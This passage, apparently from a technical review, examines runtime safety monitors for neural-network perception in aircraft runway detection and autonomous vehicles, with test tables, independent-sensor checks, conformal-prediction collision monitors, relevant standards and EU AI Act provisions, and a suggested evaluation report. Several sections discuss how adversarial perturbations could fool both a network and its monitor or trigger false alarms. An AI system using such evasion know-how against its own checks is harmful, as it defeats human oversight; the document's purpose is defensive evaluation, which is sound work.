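Dario and colleagues applied simplified versions of these metrics to their runway detector. They treated each image separately and counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. The safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong but the monitor accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected.

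The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The last column below comes from dividing the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
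|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions (ODD) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Logit check | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and logit check | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and logit check | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

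Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly half of the errors. But they also reject about 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. An image that passes all three monitors still has a 17.7% chance of a wrong output, compared with 20.2% for an image that no monitor has checked.

The logit check was the only single monitor that clearly beat random rejection. It rejected 10.6% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. The other two monitors each caught about the same share of the errors as they rejected of the images. This counts less against the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject an approach from outside the permitted cone even if the network finds the runway.

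The published error rate of 20.2% may be slightly too low. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and each image contains exactly one, so at least 21.9% of the outputs should be wrong. Dario and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the comparison.

The second test degraded the same images with blur, fog, noise and brightness changes, each at three levels. The test did not involve the ODD monitor, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The next table shows a few of the results.

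| Degradation | Network wrong | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct outputs rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by logit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |

Each figure in the table is a share of the images in that row's test. The OOD monitor caught every error under Gaussian noise, but only by rejecting practically every image, even though the network was still right on about two thirds of the images when the noise was mild. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor missed about 85% of the errors.

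The logit check did worst under severe noise, where it was most needed, catching only about one error in 17. Dario and colleagues suggest that a monitor that depends on the network's internal values is also sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. This is a serious weakness even without an attack, and a reason to add a second check that does not depend on the network.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems. They did not test an adaptive attack. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels would probably leave the image's brightness, saturation and other overall properties almost the same, and it can't affect the aircraft's measured position. An attacker might therefore have to get past only the logit check.

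### Checks that do not depend on the same image

An attacker has the most difficulty fooling both the network and a check on it when the check uses data that the attacker's change can't affect. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a segmentation network's output with the points from a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. If the network labels an area as open road but the LIDAR measures a solid object there, one of them must be wrong. Editing the camera's digital image doesn't alter the LIDAR's measurements.

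Another monitor compares the objects detected in two cameras' images. It can reveal an object that the detector missed in one image, and would also help if an attacker controlled only one camera's data. It offers less protection against a printed patch, because the patch appears in both images and the two networks may make the same mistake. Two cameras are therefore less independent than a camera and a laser.

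According to Ferreira and colleagues, these methods work mainly for geometric tasks, such as finding objects or outlining the road. A LIDAR can confirm that a sign stands beside the road, but its distance measurements don't show which speed limit is printed on it.

The designer also has to decide how the system reacts when only one of two monitors flags a frame. If either of two independent monitors can raise the alarm, an attacker has to suppress both to cause a missed alarm. But an attacker who wants a false alarm needs to trigger only one, and two monitors that each flag 5% of ordinary frames together flag nearly 10%. If both must flag a frame before the system reacts, false alarms become rare, but suppressing one monitor is enough to cause a missed alarm. A graded response can reduce this conflict. For example, the car might slow down when one monitor flags a frame and stop when both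 do.

The attacker also can't manipulate checks on operating conditions, such as the runway system's ODD monitor, if they use other sensors. But the ODD monitor can't detect a wrong runway box during a normal approach unless the designer has it compare the position calculated from the image with the position from satellite navigation. That comparison would test the network's output directly, and to pass it an attacker would have to falsify the navigation signal to match.

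### Predicting a collision instead of judging an image

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose a monitor that predicts whether a vehicle is about to break a safety rule, regardless of whether the input looks unusual. They motivate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the pole's mass, the movements became very unlike those in training, but the controller usually still kept the pole upright.

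For a car, the rule might be to stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall. A neural network uses the last five time steps to predict the car's path over the next five. The monitor takes the smallest predicted distance to a wall and subtracts 0.3 metres. It raises an alarm if the result is less than an error margin, which depends on how wrong recent predictions were. For example, if the smallest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, the result is 0.2 metres, which triggers the alarm if the margin is 0.25 metres but not if it is 0.15 metres.

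The method for setting the margin, adaptive conformal prediction, aims to cover the error in 90% of time steps. After each step, it updates the permitted share of errors δₜ by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(0.1 − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last observed error exceeded the margin and 0 if not, and γ is a small constant. Each excess lowers δₜ, which widens the margin. Lin and colleagues also train additional path predictors on cases where the original one made large errors, so that the margin does not have to become very wide.

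They tested the complete method in two simulations under unfamiliar conditions. Recall is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor recognised, and precision is the share of alarms that were justified.

| Simulation | Recall | Precision | Average warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car in a corridor, five of 21 laser readings missing | 94% | 76% | 4.75 |
| Small car in a corridor, strong noise in the laser readings | 98% | 79% | 4.89 |
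| Race car among up to five others | 98% | 59% | 4.93 |

The recall is high, but on the race track about four in ten alarms were false. Without the extra training, the monitor recognised only 56% of the dangerous situations when laser readings were missing. The additional predictors had learned from the same kind of disturbance, so the 94% does not show how well the monitor would handle a new kind.

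The guarantee applies to an average over time. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the margin covers the error in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For 200 steps, that is 79.5%. An attacker might need only a few of the steps in which the margin does not cover the error.

The more important limitation is that the monitor received the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle. Lin and colleagues deliberately assumed this to separate safety monitoring from perception. The missing laser readings disturbed the car's steering controller but not the monitor. If the monitor got the positions from an attacked camera network, it might calculate that an obstacle was a safe distance away when it was really much closer. A monitor that predicts violations therefore replaces the OOD score but still needs a trustworthy source of positions.

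### Standards and law

Standards for unusual inputs and rules about deliberate attacks are often separate, and a monitor with a manipulable score falls under both. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. An OOD monitor is a natural safeguard against such hazards. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under another road-vehicle standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer may therefore stay within the scope of ISO 21448 while testing its monitor only on sun, fog and rain, without trying an attack.

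ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. None of these three documents applies to aircraft.

For aircraft, Dario and colleagues cite EASA guidance, a concept paper on machine-learning applications that defines the operational design domain of an AI component and stresses the need for OOD monitoring. The parts they discuss concern operating limits and unusual data, not deliberate manipulation. Their own runway tests have the same focus.

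Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. Providers must take measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The measures required depend on the risks and the context, and the summary gives no perturbation budget or acceptable success rate for an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how difficult it is to put these duties into practice.

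Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the systems discussed here. The Act divides products covered by existing EU safety laws into two groups, and the second, Section B of Annex I, includes motor vehicles and civil aviation. Under the July 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Its requirements can still reach vehicles and aircraft indirectly, through more detailed EU rules under the sector laws. Diagnostic medical devices belong to the first group, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows, so Article 15 can apply directly to a monitor for medical images.

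Engineers also cannot assume that a defence is sound just because the safety literature recommends it. Ferreira and colleagues rightly warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors, but they list gradient hiding among the ways to harden a model, even though it only masks the weakness.

### What an evaluation should report

A system designer needs to know how often the monitor fails in each direction, under which attack, and at which threshold. AUROC alone provides none of this. The following entries are invented, but they show how much information would fit on half a page.

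| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50, fixed before the tests |
| Calibration data | 5,000 frames from 120 drives, none used in training |
| No attack | Accepts 12% of wrong outputs, rejects 4% of correct ones |
| Missed-alarm attack, 4/255 | Silences 91% of alarms |
| False-alarm attack, 4/255 | Triggers an alarm on 84% of accepted images |
| Joint attack, 4/255 | Wrong output and no alarm on 88% of images |
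| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, score and threshold |
| Search | 40 and 200 steps, five starting points, six weights for the joint attack |
| Tests without the gradient | Transfer from two networks, 10,000 queries per image |
| Rule over time | Reacts to five flagged frames out of ten |
| Simulation | Collisions and driving time, with and without the monitor |

The report should cover both attacks that suppress alarms and attacks that trigger false ones, because which is worse depends on the system's fallback. Missed alarms are probably the greater danger for a car that can pull over safely, but a false alarm can be just as bad for a drone with only one safe landing zone. The report should also list the joint attack, which causes a wrong output and suppresses the alarm, as a separate entry, because an attack that only suppresses the alarm may leave the network's output correct.

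Readers need the details of the search to judge a low success rate. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 independently chosen images, its true success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the tested attack, so a stronger one could exceed it.

The evaluation should keep the deployed threshold rather than reset it on the attacked images. The report should also give the threshold's uncertainty. With 1,000 independent calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. At 30 frames a second, that is about 65 to 115 false alarms a minute before the system combines them.

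Frames from one drive are not independent, so the number of drives or places can matter more than the number of images. When Dario and colleagues divided their training data, they kept all images of a runway in the same part, because near-identical images in both parts would have made the results look too good. Their 7,868 images came from only 27 runways. The same precaution applies to calibration. The report should state who could add or delete calibration images and who checked the ones with the highest scores.

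The simulation should include attacks as well as fog and sensor faults. Ferreira and colleagues describe evaluations that run the same scenario with and without the monitor, which show the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes. A third run, in which an attacker targets the network and the monitor together, would show whether the fallback still starts in time.
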